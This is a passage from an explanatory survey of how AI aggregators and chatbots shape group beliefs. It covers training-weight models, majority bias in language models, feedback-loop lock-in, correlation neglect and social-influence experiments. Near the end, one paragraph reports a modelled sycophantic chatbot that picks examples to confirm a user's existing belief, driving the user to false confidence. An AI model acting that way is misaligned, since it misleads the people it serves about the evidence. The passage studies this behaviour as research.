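
person i's next belief = (1 − βᵢ) × (weighted average of i's contacts' beliefs) + βᵢ a(t)

The *reliance*, βᵢ, is the share of attention that person i gives to the AI.

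The weights in the AI's average are called *training weights*. They can differ from people's shares of the population because some people post more or attract more engagement, or because a developer has deliberately changed them. With two groups, the weights can be described by a single number, α, which is the share of the AI's input that comes from the majority.

Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority, and two people in the same group are five times as likely to be linked as two people in different groups. The second ratio, h, is the network's *homophily*. The majority has two thirds of the evidence, so its efficient weight in the final belief is 0.667. Without an AI, its weight is 0.759.

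The example now includes an AI that takes 90% of its input from the majority (α = 0.9) and gives its previous output half the weight at each update (ρ = 0.5). Everyone gives the AI 30% of their attention (β = 0.3). The majority's private estimates average 3 days and the minority's average 2, so the benchmark is 2.67 days. The AI's first output is a weighted average of these private estimates, 2.90 days. By then, one round of conversation has moved the majority to 2.91 and the minority to 2.29. In the next round people also read the AI's output, and the minority moves up to 2.59. Everyone eventually settles on 2.84 days, compared with 2.76 without the AI.

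The table shows what happens with other training weights.

| Training weight on the majority (α) | Majority's final weight | Learning gap in days | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.759 | 0.09 | |
| 0.9 | 0.841 | 0.17 | Worse |
| 0.667 | 0.705 | 0.04 | Better |
| 0.5 | 0.608 | 0.06 | Better, but slightly overcorrected |
| 0.2 | 0.433 | 0.23 | Worse, because of overcorrection |

Training on each group in proportion to its size still gives the majority too much weight, because the AI keeps learning from people influenced by a network that favours the majority. In this example, the learning gap disappears at a training weight of about 0.60.

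These gaps are calculated for groups whose averages differ by a full day, which is unlikely in large groups if the signals are independent and right on average. With 200 people in the majority and 100 in the minority, the consensus without an AI would be about as accurate as the plain average of 289 independent people. Under α = 0.9 the figure would be 264, and under α = 0.2 it would be 241. These losses are modest, and in a very large population even the worst case in the table would produce an accurate belief. The model's distortions become serious when whole groups differ systematically, for instance because each has read a different misleading article, but then the benchmark would need different weights too.

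### What the final belief consists of

Acemoglu and colleagues derived a formula for the final belief in any network:

final belief = (α + zT) p(0) / (1 + sum of z), where z = (1 − ρ) α [I − (I − B)T]⁻¹

In this general version, α is the list of everyone's training weights, p(0) is the list of private signals, and T is the table of attention weights. B is a table with people's reliances on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. The first term comes from the AI's first output, which it computes from the raw signals. The second comes from people's beliefs after their first round of conversation.

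With two groups that rely on the AI equally, the formula reduces to a weighted average of two numbers:

majority's final weight = (1 − w) s + wα

Here s is the weight the network would give the majority without an AI, and w measures how far the AI pulls the result towards its training weight:

w = [β + (1 − ρ)βλ / (1 − (1 − β)λ)] / (β + 1 − ρ)

The number λ is the share of the difference between the groups' beliefs that remains after one round of conversation. When h = 5, λ is 0.62. In the example, w is 0.58.

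An AI that trains on the groups in proportion to their size therefore always helps when both groups rely on it equally. It moves the majority's weight from s towards its efficient value and never past it, regardless of homophily or updating speed. It may not help when the training data don't match the groups' sizes or when one group relies on it more than the other.

### Favouring the majority or the minority

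The network alone, however segregated, cannot give the majority more than π²/(π² + 1) of the influence, where π is the majority's size divided by the minority's. For a majority twice as large as the minority, the limit is 0.8. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that an AI whose training weight on the majority is above this limit always makes learning worse when both groups rely on it equally, and that the damage grows with homophily. With α = 0.9, the majority's final weight rises from 0.75 in a nearly well-mixed population to 0.84 at h = 5 and 0.89 at h = 41.

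Training weights below the limit can still be too high for a particular network. An AI with α = 0.75 makes learning worse when h is below 4 and better when h is above 4, because at h = 4 the network already gives the majority a weight of 0.75.

Favouring the minority helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. Acemoglu and colleagues proved this for training weights below one half when reliance is low enough. The table uses α = 0.4, β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, and the majority's efficient weight is still 0.667.

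| Homophily (h) | Majority's weight without AI | Majority's weight with AI | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.674 | 0.627 | Worse |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.659 | Better |
| 20 | 0.788 | 0.583 | Better |
| 41 | 0.794 | 0.526 | Worse |

In a well-mixed population, the network has almost no bias to correct, so the AI overcorrects. With moderate segregation, the AI's bias towards the minority roughly cancels the network's bias towards the majority. In a very segregated population, the groups' beliefs take longer to converge, and during that time the AI keeps feeding back an average that is biased towards the minority. The AI's pull, w, rises from 0.17 in the first row to 0.68 in the last, while the network's bias barely changes after h = 20.

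To correct for majority dominance, a developer would therefore need to know how segregated the population is. If the developer also knew how much each group relied on the AI, some range of training weights would always improve learning. In practice, nobody knows either quantity precisely, and both change.

### Why updating speed matters

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore asked whether a single training weight could work across many environments. They call an improvement *robust* if the learning gap is smaller with the AI than without it for every level of homophily in some range and every combination of reliance by the two groups, where each group's reliance can be anything from 0 to 1. The range of homophily must start above 2π and extend beyond 20π, or 4 and 40 when the majority is twice the size of the minority (π = 2). These bounds simplify the proof but are not strictly necessary.

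Under these conditions, persistence has a threshold above which some range of training weights gives a robust improvement and below which none does. This threshold is always at least one half.

A group that relies more heavily on the AI than others do loses influence over what everyone ends up believing. Suppose members of the majority give the AI 5% of their attention while members of the minority give it 60%. The majority keeps repeating its own beliefs, the AI learns them, and the minority adopts them from the AI. If the percentages were reversed, the minority's beliefs would spread to the majority in the same way.

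The next table shows the majority's final weight when the AI trains on the groups in proportion to their size (α = 0.667) and h = 41. Without an AI, that weight would be 0.794.

| Reliance on the AI | Fast updating (ρ = 0.5) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority 5%, minority 60% | 0.891 | 0.717 |
| Majority 60%, minority 5% | 0.409 | 0.634 |

When the AI updates quickly, it makes learning worse in both cases but in opposite directions, so no single training weight could fix both. Slow updating improves learning in both cases.

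If homophily can be anywhere from 5 to 41, the paper's formulas imply that the AI needs a persistence of about 0.98 to update slowly enough. At that level, the AI takes about 34 rounds of conversation to replace half of its output. A persistence of about 0.69 would be enough if homophily were known to be exactly 5 and only reliance were uncertain.

The result against fast updating depends on requiring one training weight to work even in extreme cases, such as when the majority ignores the AI almost completely and the minority relies on it almost entirely. When both groups rely on the AI equally, proportional training helps at every updating speed. Slow updating can do harm, because it strengthens the effect of whatever training weights the AI has. With α = 0.9, equal reliance of 0.3 and h = 5, raising the persistence from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the majority's final weight from 0.83 to 0.88.

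Whether a system counts as fast also depends on how often people talk. A system that summarises today's posts every hour has low persistence compared with the conversation. A language model retrained once a year has high persistence, unless it also searches the web for recent posts.

### If the AI arrives late

As ρ approaches 1, the final belief approaches the average of the initial signals, weighted by the AI's training weights. Slow updating helps because the AI's first output summarizes independent evidence, and a slow AI keeps repeating that summary long after people's beliefs have mixed.

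In the model, the AI takes this snapshot before anyone has talked, but real systems learn from text that people wrote after years of reading each other. Suppose that people in the example with h = 5 talk for five rounds before the AI appears. Less than 10% of the original difference between the groups' beliefs then remains. An AI with almost perfect persistence and proportional training would lower the majority's weight only from 0.759 to 0.750. An AI that learned from the minority alone would lower it to 0.687, so no training weight could bring it down to 0.667. After enough rounds everyone agrees, and changing the weights no longer changes the average.

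A late AI can't do much harm through its training weights either, for the same reason. But the main argument for slow updating largely disappears. Text written before AI summaries spread is free of the AI's influence, though not of people's influence on each other. To recover the lost evidence, an AI would have to learn from records of what people observed, such as trial results or first-hand reports, instead of from their current opinions.

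Persistence also has no downside in the model because the state never changes and no new evidence arrives. If a new trial showed that zinc lozenges had no effect, an AI with a persistence of 0.98 would still give the old answer half of its weight after 34 rounds. The right speed would then depend on how quickly new evidence arrives compared with how quickly people repeat old evidence, a balance the model does not include.

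People in the model also never learn whom to trust, so they give the AI the same share of their attention even if it has often been wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues left letting people choose how much to rely on different systems to future work. Having that choice could help if people can check the answers, as they can with a weather forecast. It might do little when they can only check whether other people agree, since those people have been reading the same AI.

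### One AI or several local ones

Communities often know about different things, as when people in a fishing town know about fish stocks and a hospital's staff know about its waiting times. Acemoglu and colleagues compared one *global aggregator*, which uses the same training weights on every topic, with *local aggregators*, each of which learns about one topic only from the group with first-hand evidence on it. They assumed that each local aggregator influences the group it learns from more than it influences the other group.

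Suppose the majority has tried zinc lozenges and the minority has tried a herbal tea. Each group has evidence about one remedy and starts with a belief of zero about the other. The benchmark for each remedy is the average estimate of the group that tried it. The table shows the final belief as a share of that average, with h = 5 and ρ = 0.5. People give the global aggregator 30% of their attention. In the local case, they give 30% to the aggregator for the remedy they tried and 10% to the aggregator for the other remedy.

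| | Zinc lozenges | Herbal tea |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 24% |
| One global aggregator (α = 0.667) | 71% | 29% |
| Two local aggregators | 88% | 56% |

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that local aggregators, at any updating speed, improve learning on both topics compared with no aggregator. They also proved that replacing local aggregators with a global one always makes learning worse on at least one topic. With a global aggregator, the majority's and minority's percentages of the influence always add up to 100. With local aggregators, the two percentages add up to more than 100 (144 in this example), so at least one must fall when a global aggregator replaces them.

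The size of these gains depends on the questionable assumption that somebody who has never tried the herbal tea starts out believing that it shortens a cold by zero days. Others average in that zero as if it were evidence, which is why the belief about the tea reaches only 24% of the benchmark without an AI. Real people who know nothing about a topic often say nothing, as in Banerjee, Breza and colleagues' version of the DeGroot model. If the uninformed group had no belief until it heard one from the other group, the network alone would reach 100% of the benchmark on both topics in this two-group version, and the local aggregators would have no shortfall to correct.

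The zeros are sometimes realistic. People who have never encountered a side effect may well assume that it doesn't exist, and say so. On topics like that, learning only from people with first-hand experience could help a great deal.

The second result also depends on the global aggregator using the same training weights for every topic. A single AI that learned about zinc only from the majority and about the tea only from the minority would do exactly as well as two local ones, if people relied on it in the same way. The advantage comes from giving weight to the people who know about the topic. Separate systems are one way to do this, but somebody must first find out who those people are.

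### Do language models over-represent majority views?

The model shows what follows from a given training weight, but not which weights real systems have. Developers don't publish those weights, so researchers instead compare what language models write with what people think.

The most direct evidence on summaries comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). Zhu and colleagues had 18 language models summarise written opinions from people in the United States. For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, they collected 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. They then used a separate model, which they had trained on human ratings, to score how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

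All 18 models represented the self-described minority less well. The difference was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When Zhu and colleagues used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, the average differences were 0.03 and 0.04. Random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority's smaller size alone does not explain the pattern. The two methods picked out almost entirely different people. Many who felt they were in a minority had written something quite common, often with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and many people with unusual arguments did not think of themselves as a minority.

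This is good evidence that summaries cover unusual opinions less fully, but it does not show that they amplify the majority. A summary that gave each view space in proportion to its support would also describe common views in more detail, and so would score higher with the people who hold them. A better test would compare each view's share of the summary with its share of the opinions, or of the evidence. The scoring model's ratings also correlated at only about 0.48 with individual people's ratings, although this was much higher than the correlation for any general-purpose language model. Developers have since released newer models, which may perform differently.

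The evidence is more mixed when language models answer questions themselves instead of summarising other people's answers. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reviews studies in which models imitated survey respondents. The models' average answers were often close to the population's, but they missed much of the variety in people's answers, and some studies found a bias towards dominant viewpoints. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes a similar tendency for models to write about majority populations when a prompt does not specify whom to write about.

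But a model does not necessarily favour the majority's view. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), models tend to be closer to Western values than to those of other regions, and several studies found that they lean left politically. Most people in the world are not Western, and left-leaning views are not the majority in every country. A study cited in *Population Fidelity* found that the demographic groups that models favour vary arbitrarily between models and topics. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, this could correspond to a training weight on the majority that is too high for one topic and too low for another.

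Retraining might make dominant views more dominant. *Position* (2026), a paper on communities whose languages have little online text, predicts that this will probably happen when each generation of models learns from the output of the last. The strength of the effect would depend on how much new human writing developers keep adding.

### When the AI adds errors of its own

In the model, the AI's output always lies somewhere between the beliefs of the people it learns from, but real language models can introduce errors that come from none of those people. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports simulations in which artificial agents passed opinions to each other through language models. The agents' initial opinions averaged 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. They converged on 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.44 with GPT-5.4-mini, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and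 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Each language model had its own pattern of misreading opinions. Where the mistakes went mostly in one direction, they accumulated as the agents adopted what they read and passed it on.

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that groups of language models usually reach a consensus that depends little on their starting opinions and more on the subject and the model's own biases. These results probably exaggerate what would happen among people, because the simulated agents had no outside evidence to check their opinions against.

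They point to a danger other than lopsided training weights, though. If the AI in the zinc example adds 0.02 days to its output at every update, then with β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, everyone's belief rises by 0.0075 days per round and is 0.75 days too high after 100 rounds. No choice of training weights would prevent this, because the error comes from the AI rather than from the people in the training data.

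People can slow such a drift by checking what they read. In Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, the central quantity is the size of people's errors instead of their beliefs, which gives a condition for the errors to die out:

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)A + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

Here δ is the share of errors that people catch or forget in each round, and μ is the share of their information that comes from AI. A filter removes a share κ of the AI's errors before people see them. The factor A measures how much errors grow as people pass them on, for example because people repost striking falsehoods more often.

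If sharing does not enlarge errors (A = 1), they always die out as long as people catch some of them. Suppose each round of sharing enlarges errors by 30%, people catch 10%, and 30% of their information comes from AI. The filter must then remove about a third of the AI's errors for errors to die out. If half of people's information came from AI, removing 8% would be enough, because in this model the AI passes errors on without enlarging them and replaces some of the sharing that does enlarge them. That would no longer hold if people shared the AI's mistakes more eagerly than each other's.

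Retraining speed does not appear in the condition, so it affects how quickly errors grow or fade but not which happens. This doesn't contradict the threshold for persistence that Acemoglu and colleagues found, which concerns whose evidence shapes the final belief. An AI that retrains slowly could weight everyone's evidence well and still spread its own mistakes.

AI could also reduce the evidence available to pool. Both models assume that people gather evidence, or check what they read, as much as they did before. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar drop that assumption in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, good personal advice from an AI gives people less reason to learn for themselves, and shared knowledge grows from that learning. If people cut back their effort readily enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge can eventually disappear, even though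 each person still gets good advice. Better pooling of what people have learned makes this collapse less likely.

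## Beliefs that return as new evidence

An AI that repeats people's beliefs back to them can make them too certain, even if it weights everyone's evidence correctly. Suppose a reader has one signal in favour of the zinc claim, with an accuracy of 0.6, and so is 60% confident. The reader posts this view, an AI summary includes it, and the reader later reads in the summary that zinc seems to work. If the reader takes this for a second independent signal, their confidence rises to 69%, and after another round to 77%, though they still have only one piece of evidence. Treating evidence that has come back by another route as new evidence is called *double counting*.

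In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, an AI that updates quickly also feeds current beliefs back to people, which can widen the learning gap. But that model represents each belief as a single number, with no measure of certainty. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which certainty also grows, and examines when the loop traps a population in a false belief.

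### A loop of mutual trust

The group consists of one AI and N − 1 people, all estimating the same quantity, such as how many days zinc lozenges take off a cold. Each member makes a new independent observation in every round. They keep a *private belief*, which is the average of their own observations, and an *aggregate belief*, which also includes what they have heard from others. They report only the aggregate belief. People report only to the AI, which pools the reports and broadcasts the result.

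Beliefs have a precision, which is one over the variance. The two update equations are

Cᵢ(t + 1) = Pᵢ(t + 1) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Cⱼ(t)

bᵢ(t + 1) = [Pᵢ(t + 1) xᵢ(t + 1) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Cⱼ(t) bⱼ(t)] / Cᵢ(t + 1)

Here xᵢ is the private belief of participant i, and Pᵢ is its precision, which is proportional to the number of observations. The aggregate belief is bᵢ, with stated precision Cᵢ. The trust factor wᵢⱼ is the fraction of j's stated precision that i accepts, so if it is 0.1, i counts only a tenth of that precision. The AI's trust factor for each person is τ₁, and each person's trust factor for the AI is τ₂.

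These equations would be Bayes' rule if every report were independent of what the listener already knew. But the AI's broadcast contains what each person told it earlier, and people's reports contain earlier broadcasts. On each trip from the people to the AI and back, the precision in circulation is multiplied by

return factor = (N − 1)τ₁τ₂

Qiu and colleagues proved that beliefs reach the truth if the return factor is at most 1 and settle on a false value if it is above 1. For 100 people and an AI, trust factors of 0.1 in both directions give a return factor of exactly 1. In simulations, with 15 runs at each return factor, beliefs moved towards the truth at 0.9 and 1.0, but every run at 1.1 settled on a false value.

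The theorem must mean that the aggregate belief fails to reach the truth above the threshold, although it is printed as a result about people's *private* beliefs. Private beliefs average independent observations, so they always approach the truth, and the proof in the appendix measures the error of the aggregate belief. Above the threshold, then, each person believes a wrong answer even though their private evidence points more and more clearly to the right one.

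### Either side of the threshold

A one-person version shows why the threshold matters. Somebody makes one observation per round and combines all their private evidence with their own previous aggregate belief, which comes back to them with its precision multiplied by a fixed factor. (In the full model a belief takes two rounds to return, so the factor per round is the square root of the return factor. Both cross 1 together.)

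Suppose evidence gains weight by a factor of 1.1 each time it returns. In the long run, each observation has 1/1.1 times the weight of the one before it, and the first ten hold 1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰, or about 61%, of the total weight. The final belief is only as accurate as the plain average of (1.1 + 1) / (1.1 − 1) = 21 observations, however many more arrive, but its stated certainty grows without bound.

The table compares several factors. Each entry is the number of independent observations that would justify the same accuracy or certainty.

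| Factor per round | Accuracy after 100 observations | Accuracy after 1,000 observations | Stated certainty after 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing returns) | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 198 |
| 0.9 | 96 | 996 | 910 |
| 1 | 75 | 750 | 5,050 |
| 1.1 | 21 | 21 | 1.5 million |

Below the threshold, people reach the truth but remain overconfident. At a factor of 0.9, the precision they claim approaches ten times what the evidence supports, so their margin of error is about a third as wide as it should be. A population can therefore pass Qiu and colleagues' test and still show majority amplification as excess certainty.

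### How large the error is

Under the theorem, the final belief has no chance of being exactly right above the threshold, but it can still be close. If 100 people supply all the observations and the return factor is 1.21 (1.1 per round), the group's final belief is about as accurate as 2,100 independent observations. If a single observation is typically off by two days, the group will typically be off by about an hour. Even if everyone trusted everyone else completely, the group would end up close to the average of people's first one or two observations, which for 100 people is a respectable estimate.

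The damage is much greater when the early observations share an error. If the first ten observations in the one-person version all come from a report that is a day too high, the final belief stays about 0.61 days too high, even if every later observation is right on average. Good evidence has little effect if it arrives late. A trial in round 100 that is as informative as a thousand ordinary observations would get less than 1% of the final weight.

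### A simulation with language models

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which played 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The same model played an authority that these simulated people consulted. The instructions described the authority as an expert, but it formed its views from the group's own statements. After each consultation, the simulated people updated their opinions according to an assigned level of trust. A larger model then placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

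Opinions on all four topics became less diverse and converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the question of whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court, the average opinion rose from near 0.5 to near 0.9 over 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

It is unsurprising that a group converges when it keeps reading summaries of its own opinions. The extreme opinions would be more worrying, but they probably came partly from the instructions, which told the simulated people not to call the issue complex, to take an unambiguous stance and to state it in fewer than ten words. Groups of language models also tend to drift towards their own model's biases whatever opinions they start with, as the last section described. No new evidence arrived during the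 runs, so they cannot show that a group would resist it. Most of the topics were partly questions of value, and on such questions an opinion near 0.9 is not a mistake in the theorem's sense.

Groups that include people may behave differently from AI-only groups. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on rewriting stories in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AIs balanced diversity and creativity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that mixed groups end up less polarized.

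### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another site over about a year. They reasoned that if people and models reinforce each other's beliefs, users' messages should become less varied, and should do so faster whenever the site switched to a version of ChatGPT trained on newer human data.

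They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, and used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts. They then arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure covers only concepts related to morality, politics or religion:

diversity = 1 − log(average of |T| / |Tᵤᵥ|) / log |T|

Here |T| is the size of the whole tree and |Tᵤᵥ| is the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts, u and v. The measure is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all the same.

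Over the year, diversity on this measure fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues counted concepts of every kind, diversity fell for both models.

The data fit the second prediction better. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three version changes in the data. For the last GPT-3.5 update, however, four of the five alternative measures showed no significant change, and one of those four pointed upwards.

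Qiu and colleagues then followed individual heavy users, adjusting for time, language and other differences between them. All six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two fell significantly. The main measure, based on 181 users, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). In a separate analysis, diversity fell with use among the heaviest users and rose with use among light ones, perhaps because people who found ChatGPT unhelpful stopped using it.

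These results fit a feedback loop, but they could have other causes. A new version can change which tasks people bring to a chatbot, and other events may have coincided with the three dates. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The measure also captures what people write about, not what they believe or how sure they are. Someone who asks ten questions about abortion law in one week scores low on diversity, whatever they conclude. So the study doesn't test the model's central claim, that people become more confident because an AI has returned their own beliefs to them.

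### Do people count the same evidence twice?

The model assumes that people fail to recognize when information is repeated. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, named this failure *persuasion bias* and showed that it makes a person's influence on a group depend on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are, as in the DeGroot rule. It also makes opinions on many separate issues line up along a single left–right spectrum. Repeated averaging quickly removes most patterns of disagreement. The last pattern to disappear is the same on every issue because people listen to the same contacts about everything.

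The clearest evidence of *correlation neglect*, which means treating related pieces of information as independent, comes from *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019). In the experiment, four computers each independently estimated an unknown number. Participants saw the first computer's estimate directly. Three intermediaries then each reported the average of that estimate and one other computer's estimate.

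In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so participants saw reports of 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the intermediaries worked, so they could recover the original estimates by doubling each report and subtracting 12. The best answer was the average of the original estimates, 7.75. Averaging the four reports gives 9.88, because the first computer gets 62.5% of the weight. Over many rounds, that method would be only as accurate as averaging 2.3 independent estimates. The median participant answered 9.2, compared with 8 in a group that saw the original estimates.

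Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale from 0 for a fully correct adjustment to 1 for no adjustment. The table shows the median scores in several versions of the experiment.

| Version of the task | Median neglect |
|---|---|
| Original estimates, no repetition | 0.05 |
| Repetition | 0.68 |
| Repetition, three times the reward | 0.65 |
| Repetition, with a hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
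| Repetition, with advice to work out the computers' average | 0.00 |
| Repetition, in a simpler task | 0.00 |

Participants varied widely around the medians, with some correcting fully for the repetition and others hardly at all. They did not improve over ten rounds, but they got no feedback. In a market version, 288 people traded assets worth the unknown number and learned its value after every round. Median neglect was still 0.69 among those who saw repeated information, and prices were too high or too low in the direction that neglect predicts.

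Participants could do the arithmetic and did not simply accept every number they saw. When intermediaries multiplied the estimates by 1.5, nearly everyone corrected for it. But people missed the overlap between sources, although a single prompt led most of them to notice it. An earlier version of the paper, from 2013, found the same neglect with newspaper articles about two related forecasts of German economic growth.

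This result supports the model's premise in the short run. Chatbot users have no diagram showing where an answer came from, so they are probably less able to correct for overlap than the participants were. But the experiment involved one layer of repetition, while lock-in requires people to keep making the mistake over many rounds as they grow more certain. Evidence from networks, where people talk repeatedly, is weaker. Enke and Zimmermann noted in 2013 that a direct test of persuasion bias had produced mixed results.

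A chatbot can return a user's belief to them as new evidence within a single conversation. *Sycophantic* chatbots tell users what they want to hear, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models one that picks examples as if the user's hypothesis were true. The user has no bias towards agreeable evidence, but mistakes the examples for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose a user is 60% confident in the zinc claim, and the chatbot supplies 20 reports in the mix expected if zinc worked and each report were 60% likely to be right. Twelve will be favourable and eight unfavourable, and the user will become 88% confident whether or not zinc works.

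### Evidence that never arrives

People can also misjudge evidence because they overlook what others have left out. In *Learning from Shared News*, Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2023) studied readers who learn from their own findings and from friends. Some friends share everything they find, while dogmatic friends share only what supports one side. Readers know which friends are dogmatic but slightly underestimate how often friends find something, so they mistake suppressed news for no news.

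Without that misjudgement, readers always learn the truth in the long run, however one-sided their friends are, because a dogmatic friend's silence is evidence for the other side. With it, readers who have more dogmatic friends on one side than the other still learn the truth if the news is accurate enough. Otherwise, they become certain of the answer favoured by the side with more dogmatic friends, whether or not it is true.

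Suppose zinc does not work, and a reader has four friends who share only favourable reports and one who shares everything. Everyone finds a report in 80% of weeks, but the reader thinks friends find one in only 50%. The reader will eventually become certain that zinc works if reports are right 60% of the time, but certain that it does not if they are right 65% of the time. The threshold is about 61%.

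Bowen and colleagues found that news aggregators can help by raising accuracy, even though summarising discards information. In this example, replacing each report with the majority verdict of three independent ones would raise accuracy from 0.6 to about 0.65, enough for the reader to learn the truth. An AI summary could do the same if its sources really were independent.

Bowen and colleagues cite an experiment by Enke as evidence that people neglect how the information they see was selected. Many participants ignored missing information, even though the instructions had explained the selection. Reminders reduced this error but did not eliminate it. In another experiment, participants remained too trusting of people who withheld information, even after many rounds with feedback.

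### Forces that weaken the loop

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that some forces counteract lock-in, including people's fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion. They leave open how these forces interact with the loop, but the model suggests some answers.

More independent evidence is not enough by itself. People in the model already receive some in every round, but above the threshold, returning certainty grows faster than this evidence accumulates. Extra evidence helps most if it arrives early, while it can still shape the belief that lasts.

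Recognising old evidence is more effective because it lowers the return factor. In the one-person version, somebody who discounts a tenth of what comes back reduces the factor from 1.1 to 0.99, which is enough for them to reach the truth but still leaves them overconfident. AI systems could recognise some of the old evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a way to train language models to keep their predictions stable when a conversation only relays evidence they already have, and to change them when the evidence is new. In a simulated feedback loop, models trained this way amplified beliefs less.

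Trust also tends to fall as groups grow. If it did not, the threshold would be very easy to cross, because staying within it with a million users would require the two trust factors to multiply to no more than one in a million. Qiu and colleagues remark that a poll of 5 million people might sway a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If the AI treats its users' reports as one average opinion instead of adding up their certainty, then τ₁ = 1/(N − 1) and the return factor is τ₂, whatever the size of the group. Beliefs then reach the truth as long as people accept no more certainty from the AI than it states, but the AI greatly understates how much evidence a million independent observations provide.

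Lock-in can also end if trust changes. Qiu and colleagues extended their result to trust that shifts slowly, but only if the loop stays above the threshold. In the one-person version, if the factor is 1.1 for 100 rounds and then drops to 0.9, the old belief keeps most of the weight for about 65 more rounds. It then fades, and the private evidence that people have been collecting all along outweighs it.

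## Experiments in which people see what others think

Cascades, misleading steady states and lock-in all depend on how people respond to what a platform shows them. Researchers can test this by showing other people's judgements to some participants and hiding them from the rest. But their experiments measure different outcomes, such as people's choices, attitudes or accuracy. A download count that changes which songs people choose doesn't make them less accurate, because there is no correct choice of song.

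### Songs, estimates and votes

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. Everyone else entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with no downloads.

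Downloads were more unequal in every world than in the group without counts, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of at random. The songs that people liked best without counts rarely did badly and the least liked rarely did well, but the others could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Salganik and colleagues used popularity without counts as their measure of quality. That is reasonable for music, but it means the experiment tested how counts affect people's choices, not the accuracy of their beliefs.

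In a follow-up with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although some of the best songs eventually recovered.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an early experiment on questions with right answers. The researchers paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Students worked in groups of twelve and estimated each quantity five times. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing. Seeing others' estimates made the students agree more and grow more confident, but did not make the group significantly more accurate.

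But the average they saw was a poor guide. The first estimates of the number of murders averaged 838, when the true number was 198, because a few students guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues judged the group's accuracy by the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale), which was 174. Across all six questions, the plain average was closer to the truth than a student's own first estimate only 21% of the time. Students who saw only the average would usually have done better to ignore it, so the result may be due as much to a badly chosen summary as to social influence.

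*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) questioned the finding because earlier studies had found that feedback made estimates more accurate. Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers measure the accuracy of individuals or of the group's average, since the diversity prediction theorem implies that individuals can improve even if the average does not. In one task in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six saw each other's estimates, and the median person's error fell from 11.9 to 9.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's structure on accuracy depends on how the initial estimates are distributed.

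Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect of votes on a real news-discussion site. They randomly gave some comments an artificial up-vote and others an artificial down-vote. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final scores by 25% on average. The down-vote had little lasting effect on average, because some users copied it while others corrected it.

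In the *Science* paper *Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) reported little evidence that the up-vote had merely attracted people who rate everything highly. The same kinds of users gave a larger share of up-votes, so at least part of the effect came from a change in how people judged the comments. The experiment had no independent measure of quality, but random assignment rules out the explanation that the comments with an extra vote were better.

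### A visible consensus can preserve early mistakes

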